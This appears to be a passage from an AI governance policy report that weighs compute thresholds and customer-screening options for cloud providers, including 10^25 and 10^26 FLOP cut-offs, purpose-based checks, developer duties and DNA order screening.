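Each lower threshold would mean screening more people. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 45 and 148 models would exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and between 103 and 306 would exceed 10^25. One company may train several of these models, so there would be fewer customers than models. If public estimates of compute are too high, as Kaplan says, the forecasts may be too.

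A threshold of 10^23 FLOP would give officials far more models to check, since DSIT counted 165 from 2024 alone. A running total of each customer's computing use would also flag customers who only ran models, and most of the resulting alerts would be false.

Other proposals would raise the threshold instead. Epoch AI points out that a fixed threshold will cover many models unless officials raise it, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. It would catch only about 14 to 16 models a year, which keeps the work manageable, but models with a capability that worried officials one year could fall below the threshold the next.

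Officials would also need to know how fast to lower the threshold. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that AI companies pace themselves by pretraining loss, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have published their figures. Regulators could use such data to judge how capable a model can now be trained with a given amount of compute. Kaplan warns that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, which teaches models to solve problems and write code, so officials would also have to test finished models. Loss has fallen so quickly in 2026 that reviewing the threshold only every few years would be too slow.

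### Screening by customer or purpose

A provider could check all its customers without using a compute threshold, but the number screened would rise from perhaps a few hundred to everyone who rents a chip. The light identity check that Egan and Heim proposed would help investigators trace someone after an incident, but a graduate student removing safeguards from a model would pass it easily.

Checking by purpose would involve fewer people. A provider could put extra questions to biotechnology companies and anyone who mentions pathogens or toxins. That might mean thousands of customers, nearly all of them harmless, and dishonest researchers would avoid the questions by describing their work as something else. The approach suits public schemes better, since they already ask for a plan.

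Governments could also place the duty on developers, whatever the size of their models. In November 2026 California's government recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, with independent testing during training and before release (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Such a rule would not require compute providers to screen any more customers. It would cover a company that makes a small biology model, but probably not a person who secretly modifies a downloaded one.

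### Checking only the largest runs

The remaining choice is to use customer checks only for large training runs and leave smaller ones to other controls. This requires screening the fewest people. So few organisations can pay for a run of 10^26 operations that a provider could investigate each of them thoroughly.

After Kaplan's disclosure, though, a threshold of 10^26 looks too high even for this modest aim. A threshold of 10^25 would cover most new frontier models and, for about a year, the developers catching up with them. It would probably mean screening dozens of customers, or a few hundred if the total includes inference, each spending at least $19 million at current prices.

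Dangers from training runs below the threshold would need checks at other points. Before publishing a model, open-weight developers could test whether it remains safe with its safeguards removed. Companies that make DNA to order could screen each order for dangerous sequences, as many already do. That check works the same way whether the customer designed the sequence with a large model, a small one or none.
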